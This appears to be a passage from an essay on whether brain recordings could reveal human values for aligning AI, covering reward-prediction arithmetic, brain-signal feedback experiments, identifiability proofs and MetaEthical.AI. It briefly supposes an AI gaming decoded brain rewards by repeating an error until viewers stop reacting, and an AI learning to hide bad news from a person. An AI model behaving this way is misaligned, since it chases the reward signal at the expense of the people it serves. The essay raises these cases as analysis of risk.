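One way is to train artificial networks on tasks that brains also perform, such as recognising objects, and compare their internal activity with brain recordings. If a network with one objective matches the brain much better than networks with other objectives, the brain may share that objective. Neuroscientists have learned a lot this way about which networks resemble which brain areas, but according to the roadmap, the method probably can't single out an objective. In one study it cites, people who spoke only English listened to podcasts.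 A network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English predicted their brain responses equally well. The listeners' brains presumably weren't translating German, so a good match doesn't reveal the objective.

More data and bigger networks haven't solved this. Scores for how well networks match the visual system had stayed roughly flat on nine datasets over six years. The roadmap suggests that the networks are too similar, that the tests don't distinguish them well, and that the scores are noisy. Even complete success might not help with values. An objective such as predicting the next word could explain how Ines understands a sentence about a flood, but not why the flood upsets her.

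The roadmap also suggests cataloguing evolutionarily old objectives, such as those behind hunger and parental care, and building some of them into AI agents. This is close to Byrnes's proposal to study innate drives. Many such drives weaken as the animal satisfies them, so an AI with similar drives might value each additional paperclip less and stop making them before it had turned the world into paperclips. But some human rewards don't fade so reliably. The roadmap mentions a speculation that the brain processes money through the same pathways as food, which people can keep wanting after they have eaten enough.

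Mineault and colleagues would leave out some drives, such as aggression and power-seeking. That seems wise, but someone would have to know which parts of the inferred objective produce them, so the objective would still need to be partly legible.

### Working backwards from surprise

The remaining route in the roadmap is to infer the brain's reward function using reinforcement learning. If dopamine neurons carry the prediction error $\delta$, researchers could rearrange its formula to get

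$$r = \delta + V(s) - \gamma V(s')$$

and calculate the reward. They would need to know $V$ as well, but for some comparisons it cancels out.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and Ines starts out expecting her evening to be worth 4. Walking through the rain gives her a reward of −2, and she then expects 6 from the rest of the evening, so $\delta$ is −2 + 6 − 4 = 0. As in the earlier example, learning that dinner is on gives an error of 2 and eating it gives 0, so the errors add up to 2. If she had stayed in with the leftovers, the only error would have been 3 + 0 − 4 = −1. The two sums differ by 3, and so do the evenings' total rewards, which are 6 and 3. Someone who could record only her prediction errors could therefore work out which evening was more rewarding, and by how much.

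This might work for learned standards too. A young songbird memorises its tutor's song and then practises. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when its own singing sounds better than expected and fire less when it sounds worse. The bird gets no external reward for singing well, so the reward must come from comparing the sound with its memory. Recording these dopamine signals could reveal the standard to a researcher who had never heard the tutor.

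The arithmetic assumes that both evenings start from the same expectations and that $V$ doesn't change between them. It also assumes a single reward signal, but dopamine signals vary between cells and depend on the animal's internal state, so the same dinner will produce different errors depending on how hungry Ines is. The method covers only evenings she has had, so a model would still have to generalise from them to a world where nobody needs to work.

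The usual way to infer rewards is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and asks which reward function would make it likely. It needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want, because different combinations of rewards and planning errors can produce the same behaviour. Brain data could help to choose between them. A simple version would look for

$$\hat{R} = \arg\max_R \left[\log P(\text{choices} \mid R) + \lambda \log P(\text{brain signals} \mid R)\right]$$

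where $\lambda$ sets how much the brain signals count. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning uses only the first term.

Suppose Ines stays on the sofa. One explanation is that she prefers leftovers to her friend's cooking. Another is that she prefers the dinner but failed to get up. A method that assumes she plans well might treat her behaviour as four times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. If her brain responds more strongly when she thinks about the dinner, the signals might be ten times as likely under the second as under the first. With $\lambda$ at 1, the combined evidence favours the second explanation by 10 to 4.

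But the second term needs its own assumption about how rewards show up in brain signals. If the signal reflects salience instead of value, the brain data could make the wrong answer look more certain.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes the use of brain recordings in inverse reinforcement learning as underexplored. Most existing studies infer rewards from behaviour alone and compare the result with brain activity afterwards. Inverse reinforcement learning works best in small artificial problems, and its usual assumptions about human rationality probably don't hold. Most human experiments on reward use gambling games and similar tasks, which are good for isolating one mechanism but reveal little about what people find rewarding in ordinary life. The paper adds that a person's reward function changes with age and social setting, so even a perfect inference would eventually become outdated.

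### Adding a brain signal to human feedback

Maël Donoso's proposal, published in January 2026, is closer to how companies train AI now. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso suggests recording the raters' brains while they judge the answers. He calls this reinforcement learning from human brain. He works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in Lausanne, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea.

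In his version, training favours answers with a high value of

$$r + \alpha b - \beta \log \frac{q}{q_0}$$

where $r$ is the rating that the second model predicts for an answer, $q$ is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and $q_0$ is the probability that an earlier version of it would have done so. The last term discourages the model from drifting too far from the earlier version. Donoso's addition is $b$, a number derived from activity in areas such as the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much it counts.

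Suppose Ines rates a frank answer about her health 0.6 and a comforting one 0.5, but the brain signal is 0.2 for the frank answer and 0.8 for the comforting one. The frank answer wins by 0.62 to 0.58 if $\alpha$ is 0.1, but the comforting answer wins by 0.90 to 0.70 if $\alpha$ is 0.5. Her brain data doesn't determine $\alpha$, so when her rating and her reaction conflict, the developers decide which one represents her values.

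Donoso also suggests less direct uses. Training could use signals of confidence to give more weight to ratings that people were sure about, and signals of surprise to pick out answers that need a closer look. These uses seem safer because they would leave the judgement to the rater. For example, if a signal showed doubt, the AI could give less weight to Ines's hasty rating without replacing it.

The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method. It suggests starting with existing models that predict brain activity, then adding electrodes to rating sessions that companies would run anyway, and gathering larger datasets only if the early results are good. The first step would be cheap, but it would reveal little about any particular person. A model trained on other people's recordings can predict a typical reaction to a frank diagnosis, but it would also need data from Ines to predict how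 her reaction differs.

As evidence that the approach might work, Donoso cites earlier experiments in which brain signals guided robots, and a new one on image generation. These experiments tested much simpler signals than the ones he wants to use.

### What experiments have done

*EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Ten people each looked at 130 computer-generated images with the prompts that produced them, and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted these answers from the EEG with 80.68% accuracy.

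The researchers then used the decoder to control an image generator. When the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model rewrote the prompt and the generator made a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, people were satisfied with 64.76% of the first images and 92.38% of the final ones.

This gain includes any improvement from rewriting the prompt and trying again. Suppose each new image has a 65% chance of pleasing the viewer, and a decoder that is right 80% of the time decides when to stop. Out of 100 images, it would correctly accept 52 and wrongly accept 7, so about 88% of the accepted images would be satisfactory even if rewriting the prompt didn't help. The viewer could do the same job by pressing a button, with fewer mistakes. The system could still be valuable to people who can't press one, whom Zhang and colleagues had in mind. But the generator's weights never changed,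 so nobody had used the brain signals to train it to value anything.

Robot experiments have gone further, because the signals affected what the robots learned. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025), a master's thesis, used error-related potentials, which are brief EEG responses that occur when someone notices a mistake. A simulated robot arm had to move a can without hitting a lemon, a cereal box and other objects. At each step it received a reward of $1 - p$, where $p$ was the decoder's estimated probability that a person had noticed an error. It also received ordinary rewards for finishing and penalties for collisions.

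With the brain signal, the arm succeeded 39% of the time in the last third of training. It never succeeded with the ordinary rewards alone, and it succeeded 54% of the time when programmers added a reward for following an ideal path to the ordinary ones. Success rates varied widely between runs, but the brain signal still made a large improvement. The decoder was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people, so even a mediocre signal helped.

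However, the EEG came from 12 people who had watched a different robot in an earlier study, and Kim replayed their recordings during the simulation. Something other than their judgement must therefore have determined which recording went with which of the arm's movements, presumably a rule about what counted as an error. If so, the experiment shows that a robot can learn from a reward as noisy as decoded EEG, but the rule supplied the values.

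*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) describes a similar experiment that varied the weight given to the signal. The robot succeeded 22% of the time without the signal, 37% at the best weight, and 14% at the highest weight. The results varied so much that some of these differences may be due to chance. Kim, by contrast, got the best results at the highest weight tested, so developers can't just take the right weight from earlier studies.

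Another set of experiments used functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), in which a headband shines infrared light through the forehead to measure changes in blood flow. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) recorded 25 people while they watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird. They used decoders to distinguish good performance from bad based on the recordings. The average F1 score (100% means finding every case with no false alarms) was 67% with two levels of performance and 46% with more.

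In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues (2026) then used recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube and put it in the right place. They tried adding the decoded signal to the reward, to the estimated value of each action, and to the priority that decides which past experiences the robot learns from most. Adding it to the estimated values helped most, while adding it to the reward, the most obvious way to use a brain signal of approval, made little or no difference.

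When the researchers deliberately added errors to the decoder's output, the gain shrank, so the robot was learning from the decoded signal. But the recordings helped only early in training, and stopped improving the robot's learning once it could succeed more than about a fifth of the time. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use brain recordings to correct an AI that is already competent.

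There is little evidence from electrodes inside the brain. Donoso mentions one 2025 study by Aquino and colleagues in which recordings from the cingulate cortex guided a model on a decision task. At least one study has also tried to combine brain signals with inverse reinforcement learning. Kim cites this 2021 study by Batzianoulis and colleagues, which used error-related potentials to customise robot arms for people who need assistance.

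*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) comes closest in design to $\hat{E}$. It trains a network to predict a person's EEG response from images of a driving scene, and uses the prediction as part of the reward for a self-driving car. The person doesn't have to wear electrodes while the car learns, and the car can get the signal before an error occurs. The same design could in principle work for plans described in words, but it would need far more varied recordings.

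### Is a recording worth more than a rating?

None of the robot experiments measured whether brain data works better than ordinary human feedback, so the case for using it depends on what it might add. Kim compared EEG with rewards written by programmers, and Santaniello and colleagues left the comparison with other kinds of human feedback to future work.

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* describes two situations in which brain data would be worth collecting: when behaviour can't reveal the information, and when brain data provides more information for the money. The second is hard to achieve. The paper cites an estimate that people's actions convey at most about 10 bits per second. Among the systems it lists, electrodes in the brain reached 13.33 bits per second when decoding speech, and fMRI reached 6.95 when decoding text. One fNIRS system reached only 0.078, or about one yes-or-no answer every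 13 seconds. None of these systems was decoding values, which may be harder.

In the image experiment, the decoder was 80.68% accurate. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, each recording provided about 0.29 bits of information about whether the person was satisfied. A reliable button press provides 1 bit, so it would take three or four recordings to replace one press.

Donoso replies that companies already pay people to rate answers, so adding an EEG cap would cost little. That's fair, but EEG mainly records the cortex and can't locate activity precisely. To record the ventral striatum, one of his main targets, without surgery, companies would have to put the raters in an fMRI scanner, which costs much more. The roadmap recommends recording each person for at least tens of hours, and ideally hundreds, because the data are noisy. By comparison, Santaniello's participants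 spent two to five minutes on each task.

People's brains also differ. In Santaniello and colleagues' 2025 study, decoders trained on other people improved after some training on the new person. Average scores rose by 17% for two levels of performance and by 41% for more than two. Ines would therefore probably need her own recordings, though fewer than if her decoder were trained from scratch.

The speed of brain recordings is a weaker advantage than it sounds. An error-related potential appears soon after a person notices a mistake, without any decision to press a button. But fNIRS and fMRI are slow because they depend on blood flow, and fNIRS takes five to seven seconds to show a response. Even with EEG, it can be hard to tell when the judgement happened. In the image experiment, the researchers timed it from the button press, using the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the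 press. They couldn't do that with someone who was unable to press a button.

Brain data might be more useful for measuring how strongly someone feels. If Ines slightly prefers one flat but hates the thought of a new motorway, a simple choice on each wouldn't show which preference was stronger. The evidence that decoders can capture such differences is mixed so far. In the 2026 robot experiment, when people had watched the robot and the signal adjusted its estimated values, a decoder that estimated how bad each action was beat one that only separated good actions from bad. When people had controlled the robot themselves, the decoder that estimated how bad each action was did worst. A stronger signal might also mean that Ines was more alert or that the headband fitted better that day. Researchers could get some of the same information by asking her how much she minded.

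Donoso values brain signals partly because some are involuntary and so, he thinks, somewhat objective. These signals could reveal that Ines had approved an answer just to be polite. But an involuntary reaction isn't necessarily a truer judgement. If her doctor gives her bad news, she may feel awful and still be glad to know. An AI trained on that feeling could learn to keep such news from her, which would be worse than the flattery that ratings sometimes encourage. When people can communicate, involuntary signals are probably most useful as a reason to ask them another question.

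### Has the model learned her evaluation?

A decoder can only be as good a guide to someone's values as the labels used to train it. In the image experiment, the labels were people's own ratings, so a perfect decoder would have reproduced those ratings. In the fNIRS studies, researchers calculated the labels from the agent's performance, without asking anyone. Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that these labels may not reflect what the participants thought. If Ines preferred a slow, careful robot to an efficient one, training would treat her preference as a decoder error.

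The signal may also track something that merely accompanies bad outcomes. In the 2025 recordings, the robot's "suboptimal" behaviour was to move smoothly to the wrong place, while its worst behaviour included jerky movements and dropping or throwing the block. A decoder could tell these apart by detecting how startling they were, and might then score a robot well for smoothly throwing away Ines's passport.

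Some evidence counts against the simplest explanations of this kind. In the image experiment, decoding worked best one to two seconds before the button press, and removing the electrodes over the front of the head reduced accuracy most, from 80.68% to 75.88%. Zhang and colleagues reasonably infer from this that the decoder wasn't just detecting preparation to move a finger. But many of the prompts tested whether an image followed instructions, such as showing seven ice cubes and three coins, so the decoder may have detected a mismatch between the picture and the words, which is only one reason to dislike a picture.

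Another problem with error-related potentials is that they respond to *unexpected* errors. Suppose the decoder puts the probability of a noticed error at 0.9 the first time Kim's arm hits the lemon. If a viewer gets used to this and the probability falls to 0.3, the arm's reward rises from 0.1 to 0.7, although it is still hitting the lemon. An AI could therefore increase its reward by repeating an error until people expect it.

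Researchers could test whether a model has learned a person's evaluation of what she sees by changing what she wants while showing her the same thing. They could tell Ines that the cube belongs on the left, record her brain activity as she watches the robot put it there, then tell her that it belongs on the right and show her the same movement again. They would also have to vary how often the robot succeeds, so that she expects failure in some sessions and success in others. A model that has learned her evaluation should change its score when her goal changes, but not when only her expectations do. If it gives the movement the same score under both goals, it has learned about the movement rather than her evaluation of it.

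That would still only show that the model could follow a goal someone had given her an hour earlier. For values that matter more, researchers would need to compare two models, one trained on Ines's ratings and the other on the same ratings plus her brain recordings, and see which better predicted her considered judgements on new moral questions. The ratings-only model should get extra ratings that cost as much as the recordings. In the closest study so far, researchers fine-tuned language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions and found no benefit. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, which cites the study, suggests that there may have been too little data. This is plausible, since fine-tuning on fMRI has improved how well speech models handle meaning. If more data doesn't help either, developers would do better to spend the money on asking Ines more questions.

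## If every neuron could be read, would the person's values be determined?

Many of the problems with brain recordings come from poor data, and better scanners might solve those. If someone had a complete record of what Ines does and could also read every neuron in her brain, would that settle what she values? This is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data rule out all but one account of her values.

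Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the record of a person's behaviour wouldn't determine her values. Their proof doesn't cover her neurons, but it shows what a brain scan would have to add.

### Four explanations of a night on the sofa

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function $R$ together with a planner $p$. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person does in every situation. An account of someone's values fits her behaviour if

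$$p(R) = \pi$$

On a wet Thursday Ines can go to her friend's house or stay at home, and she stays. All of these accounts fit:

| Account | Reward for going | Reward for staying | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes staying in | 0 | 1 | Picks the higher reward |
| She hates staying in, but always acts against her own interests | 0 | −1 | Picks the lower reward |
| She doesn't care either way | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards and stays |
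| She would rather go, but gets caught up in a series | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward, unless a new episode is starting |

Reversing both the rewards and the planner in the account where Ines likes staying in produces the account where she acts against her own interests. Watching her for longer wouldn't help to choose between them, because picking the lowest value of $-R$ is the same as picking the highest value of $R$, so the two accounts agree in every situation. If she goes out on dry Thursdays, for example, the reversed account gives going out a lower reward than staying in on those days, and still predicts that she goes out.

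The general result is just as simple to prove. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and returns that policy. So unless we assume something about Ines's planner, her behaviour is compatible with every reward function, even one that rewards her for other people's hunger.

The other known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious than this one. Doubling all of Ines's rewards leaves her ranking of outcomes unchanged, so it doesn't matter which version an AI uses. Others disappear if an observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. This one remains because the observer doesn't know how rational Ines is.

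It also matters in practice. Suppose an AI has to decide whether to send Ines to her friend's house, and her rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it sends her, her true rewards might be −1 for going and 1 for staying, so she would lose 2, the largest possible loss. Keeping her at home risks the same loss, since the rewards might be the other way round. Tossing a coin limits her expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show more generally that, whatever an AI does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible one.

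### Why the simplest account is no better

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't rule out the idea that Ines always acts against her own interests. They measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

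Suppose the shortest program that reproduces Ines's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. An account of her behavior pairs a planner with a reward function, and it fits her if applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. That step takes perhaps another 100 bits, so no account that fits can be shorter than 999,900 bits. But an account whose planner ignores the rewards and follows her policy is only slightly longer than the policy itself, at perhaps 1,000,100 bits. The same is true of an account that gives a reward of 1 to each thing Ines does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that always picks the higher reward. These two accounts are about as simple as any could be, but they are useless as descriptions of her values.

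A sensible account of Ines's values is probably longer, because it has to describe her biases exactly. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and seemed to have a larger effect for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to specify how strongly such irrelevant numbers affect Ines and how much she would pay without them.

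Armstrong and Mindermann argue that even though her policy includes all her biased choices, separating the bias from the preference takes further judgements, and people make these differently. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a gambling puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This part of the case is informal, and they present it as a conjecture.

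However, the reversed account is a problem even if the conjecture is wrong. If the correct account of Ines were the simplest, reversing its planner and rewards would make it only a few bits longer. An AI that preferred simple accounts would have almost no reason to choose the correct one over the one that inverts everything she cares about.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Someone could invent a programming language in which the correct account has the code "0" and all the others have very long codes, but they would need to know the correct account first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference, because a program that ignores the rewards and follows Ines's policy also runs fast. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would still allow an account in which the planner ignores rewards on wet days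 and the reward function gives a reward of 1 to whatever Ines does on dry days.

A commenter on a later essay by Armstrong objected that dividing a program into parts usually makes it shorter. When two hockey teams change ends, for instance, it's easier to describe what happens next if the description already separates what each team wants from how it plays. The shortest program for Ines might therefore contain a part that corresponds to her preferences. That seems plausible to me as a description of programs, but the account that ignores rewards can include the whole program, including that part, in its planner. To use the commenter's idea, someone would have to look inside the program and recognise which part corresponded to her preferences.

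People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Nobody can derive these from observation alone. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that training an AI on human feedback requires a similar assumption about how people's preferences relate to the rewards behind them. They studied whether researchers could influence people to express their preferences in a way that better fits the assumed model. This might make the assumption more accurate, but researchers would still have to make it.

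### What the inside of a brain adds

The proof treats Ines as a set of actions, so reading her neurons might seem to defeat it. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside does help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, three kings and two tens. Only one pair of cards would give Bob a better hand. If his cards were random, he would have a 1 in 990 chance of holding that pair, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands and the winner will take the money.

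Alice may call because she wants the money and has worked out that Bob almost certainly has a weaker hand. Or she may call because she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he has the better cards. Her reasoning differs between the two cases even though her action is the same. If Alice were a program, one version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was *below* 50%. Anyone who could read the code would know which version it was.

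They would know because a programmer had given the variables helpful names, such as "P_win". Neurons don't have names. If the variable were called "x17", a reader would first have to show that it represented a chance of winning rather than a chance of losing or an estimate of Bob's mood.

In later work Armstrong distinguished three kinds of access to an agent. Black-box access lets someone put the agent in any situation and see what it does, but not look inside. White-box access also reveals the algorithm that produces the behaviour. Structured white-box access adds labels that explain what the parts of the algorithm do, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selection". Reading every neuron in Ines's brain would give white-box access, but extracting her values would also require the labels.

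Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good guide for choosing among the many algorithms that can produce the same behaviour, but it's a poor guide for labelling an algorithm's parts. An algorithm might have two parts that each receive information from the senses and pass their results to a third, which chooses an action. One of the two could be beliefs and the other preferences, but swapping those labels leaves the diagram of the algorithm unchanged. And if nobody has fixed where the parts begin and end, one could draw the boundaries so that action selection includes almost everything, while beliefs and preferences are just connections leading into it. Applied to Ines's brain, this gives the same account as before, in which rewards are ignored.

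The same difficulty arises with more familiar parts. Suppose a perfect scan of Ines's brain finds three circuits. Circuit X produces 4 for going out and 3 for staying in, circuit Y adds 2 to staying in whenever a new episode starts, and a third circuit picks the option with the higher total. On Thursday an episode starts, and Ines stays in because the total is 5 for staying in and 4 for going out.

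Three accounts of X and Y predict the activity of every neuron equally well. In the first, X contains her values and Y is a bias that the makers of the series exploit. In the second, X and Y together are her values, and she likes the series more than she admits. In the third, X is the biased part and overrates visits because people have always told her that she ought to get out more. A scan might show that Y makes her want the next episode without making her enjoy it, but that makes Y a bias only if enjoyment is what counts.

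Still, white-box access rules out many accounts of a person's values. If an account must describe parts that really exist, nobody can claim that Ines has a separate stored wish for each thing she does unless the scan finds those wishes. Some of the remaining assumptions are also easy to accept. X's numbers alone don't show whether high means good or bad, but if they are high for sugar and low for burns, few people would hesitate to assume that high means good. Assumptions about whether Y is a bias or a taste are far more controversial, although the theorem makes all such assumptions look equally arbitrary.

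Armstrong hopes that enough assumptions of this kind would leave only a few reasonable ways to label a brain. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and someone who goes red and shouts is probably angry. Even these assumptions need care, since Ines's appetite changes within an evening, while her belief that her friend lives across town hasn't changed for years. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, his plan starts from simple comparisons a person makes and the mental model she was using at the time. It sorts the comparisons by level, separating her views about which preferences to have from the preferences themselves, and combines them from the top down into a utility function over whole histories of the world.

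Armstrong doesn't claim to know whether this will work. In his optimistic scenario, a few assumptions are enough for an algorithm to sort a brain into plausible parts. In his pessimistic one, preferences, beliefs and biases overlap so much that even many labelled examples wouldn't separate them. A commenter suggested that no part of the brain's algorithm might correspond to preferences, and that they might exist only in an observer's description of it. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might be a natural one.

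### When does brain activity count as evidence of welfare?

Economists have argued about a similar problem. Standard welfare economics counts people as better off when they get what they choose, as long as their choices are consistent. In effect, it assumes people plan well, so if Ines stays at home, she counts as better off there. Behavioural economists think some choices are mistakes, and some of them hope brain data will show which.

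Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended the older approach in their 2008 essay *The Case for Mindless Economics*. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* cites them when warning that brain images can make a disputed judgement about welfare look like a scientific fact. Bernheim (2009), in *On the Potential of Neuroeconomics*, was more hopeful. He thought neuroscience could contribute something to economics, including to questions about welfare, though people often misunderstood and exaggerated what it could contribute.

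Teenage smoking shows what that might be. In one model, a teenager who starts smoking has weighed the pleasure against the future harm and made no mistake. In another, cues such as the sight of a cigarette trigger smoking that goes against his long-term interests. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* reports that the two models predict the same smoking, the same response to expected price changes, and even the same stated wish to stop, but different reward prediction errors. Brain data could distinguish between them, just as it might help to explain why Ines stayed on the sofa. This is progress on the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The comparison depends on knowing how the recorded signal relates to the prediction error. If researchers know only that one rises with the other, they can't separate models that rank moments in the same order of surprise but differ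 in how surprising each moment is. Existing studies of teenagers don't meet the conditions for the comparison, so it is possible only in principle.

The same paper shows that no such data can identify the standard of welfare. It uses a model in which people act on a mixture of long-run and short-run utility,

$$U = \lambda u_L + (1 - \lambda) u_S$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the long run. Take the man who says he wants to quit smoking but never does. Suppose a cigarette is worth −2 to him in the long run and +4 in the short run, and not smoking is worth 0. When $\lambda$ is 0.8, a cigarette is worth −0.8 to him and he doesn't smoke. When he sees someone else light up, $\lambda$ falls to 0.5, the cigarette is worth +1 and he smokes.

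A perfect scan might reveal every number in this example, but it still wouldn't show whether removing the cue would make him better off. By not smoking, he gains 2 if the standard is long-run utility and loses 4 if it is short-run utility. Whoever evaluates his life chooses the standard, and that choice doesn't affect his behaviour or his neurons, so it can't be read from either.

Governments make this choice without any brain data. The United Kingdom's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 restricts tobacco sales by date of birth. The government assessed the policy by a health standard, valuing each additional year of life in good health at £70,000. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* concludes that brain measurements could have helped explain why teenagers start smoking, but couldn't have justified judging the policy by health.

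This conclusion follows partly from the model's assumption that the standard of welfare plays no role in producing behaviour. Someone could decide instead that people are better off when they get what they would endorse on reflection. Reflection happens in the brain, so a complete scan would then be relevant to what that standard implied for each person, but the decision to use the standard would still come from argument.

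### Ku's route from a brain to its values

The most detailed scheme of this kind is MetaEthical.AI, which the philosopher June Ku wrote as a program and then summarized in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019). It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult human brains in it. A causal model specifies how each variable depends on others, so it can be used to calculate what would happen if someone changed one of them. Ku compares the scheme to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run.

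For each brain, the program looks for the decision algorithm that the brain implements. This is a description in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices instead of neurons. A function $f$ translates states of the brain into states of the algorithm, and the translation has to stay correct as time passes. Roughly,

$$f(T(b)) = D(f(b))$$

where $b$ is a state of the brain, $T(b)$ is the state that follows it, and $D$ gives the algorithm's next state. If $b$ translates as "Ines prefers dinner and believes that her friend is in", and the algorithm then decides to go, her neurons must move into a state that translates as deciding to go. The program considers the brain's responses to all possible inputs, so the translation also has to work for evenings that Ines has never had.

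This rules out accounts that match her behaviour without matching anything in her head, but not the reversed account. A translation could still turn every preference into its opposite and have the algorithm pick whatever it preferred least. Ku therefore adds more criteria. The algorithm should give a short description of how the brain's states change, its beliefs should be consistent with the laws of probability, and its choices should serve its preferences. It should also be ambitious, which means explaining as much of the brain's activity as possible.

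Together these make the interpretation charitable, in the philosophical sense that, other things being equal, we should interpret people as making sense. In a discussion about consciousness, Ku said that we need a compelling reason to interpret someone as speaking falsely nearly all the time if we can instead interpret them as often speaking the truth. A charitable reader would reject the reversed account at once, because it makes Ines fail at everything she tries. But charity is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, so Ku's scheme is consistent with their result and relies on this assumption to get around it.

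An interpretation can also be too charitable. The most charitable account of Ines's evening is that she loves the series, since that would make her choice entirely rational. Ku avoids this by including higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to value and how to decide. If Ines wishes the start of an episode had no hold over her, counting circuit Y among her values would mean that she goes against her own standards. An interpretation has to be charitable at both levels, and at the higher level that is a reason to exclude Y.

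Next, the program works out her rational utility function, which is roughly what she would value if she chose her values better by her own standards. It simulates every way she might continue from her present state, then combines the resulting values. A continuation counts for more if it better satisfies her higher-order standards, is more likely, and stays close to who she is. Ines might come to favour the medicine that stops ageing because she has thought about who would get it, or because she has had a stroke. The first continuation should count for much more than the second.

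Ku first tried to take people's standards directly out of the brain, then decided the brain was too messy for that and turned to simulating continuations. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to extract an evaluator, because Ku gave up on removing the relevant part even while assuming perfect knowledge of every neuron.

Finally, the program translates each person's values into preferences about things in the world, and uses a social welfare function to combine them. Ku likens this to finding the centre of gravity of everyone's preferences. A reader noticed that the original version only ranked outcomes. If Ines ranks three flats A, B and C in that order, the ranking doesn't show whether she would take B or a coin toss between A and C. Ku agreed and planned to have people rank gambles as well as outcomes.

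Another comment was that the compromise depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Counting two nearly identical towns as two outcomes instead of one changes how far apart people's rankings are, which can change the result. Ku replied that the first version takes the list of outcomes as given. A complete scan of everyone's brain wouldn't supply that list, so somebody has to decide that too.

### Objections and replies

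Some readers doubted that anyone could compute all this. One expected to find steps that nobody knows how to carry out, and pointed to the mapping from each brain to the values of its rational self. Ku answered that only Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and that a finite approximation could replace it. The rest could run in principle, though it might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. About 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had an automated test.

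This answers the objection as the reader stated it, but it leaves the scheme almost impossible to check. Even 300 neurons that are each either on or off have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible patterns, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody can run the program on a worm, let alone on Ines, to see whether its answers are sensible. Ku expects a real AI to use approximations, perhaps based on ordinary data about people instead of brain scans, and thinks it still needs an accurate idea of what it is approximating. That's a good reason to write the definition down. But if the approximation gave a strange answer, we wouldn't know whether the approximation or the definition was wrong.

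Other readers asked how the program would tell a distortion from a value, since what is a bias in one person may be a taste in another. Ku defines a distortion as a change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order standards. By that definition, Y is a bias in Ines but may be a taste in her neighbour, who is happy to spend his evenings that way. I think this is the best part of the scheme, because it lets people differ without counting every impulse as a value.

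The approach works less well when a person's standards conflict. Ines may think that she should see her friends more and also that she should stop judging how she spends her evenings. One reader suggested that people's basic norms leave their moral views very underdetermined, and that much depends on the competition for status around them. Some people may even want to protect their present views from further reflection. Ku replied that the program follows correct reasoning from people's norms and avoids the influence of status. However, if Ines could reason correctly from her norms to several different conclusions, the program has to average them. The result would be a compromise among the people she might become, which perhaps none of them would accept.

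Ku makes a related criticism of a proposal by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, to simulate whole people while they reflect. The simulations would carry people's biases along with their moral reasoning, and might stagnate or gradually turn into different people. But Ku's continuations also start from whole brains, so the weights have to remove whatever the biases contribute, which they can do only if the program has already identified the person's standards correctly.

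Another objection is that values depend on what lies outside the head. A thermostat contains a metal spring that bends with temperature and opens or closes a switch. The same thermostat might keep a room warm if connected to a heater or cool if connected to an air conditioner, so nobody could tell its goal by examining the spring. If brains are like this, reading every neuron wouldn't be enough to determine a person's values.

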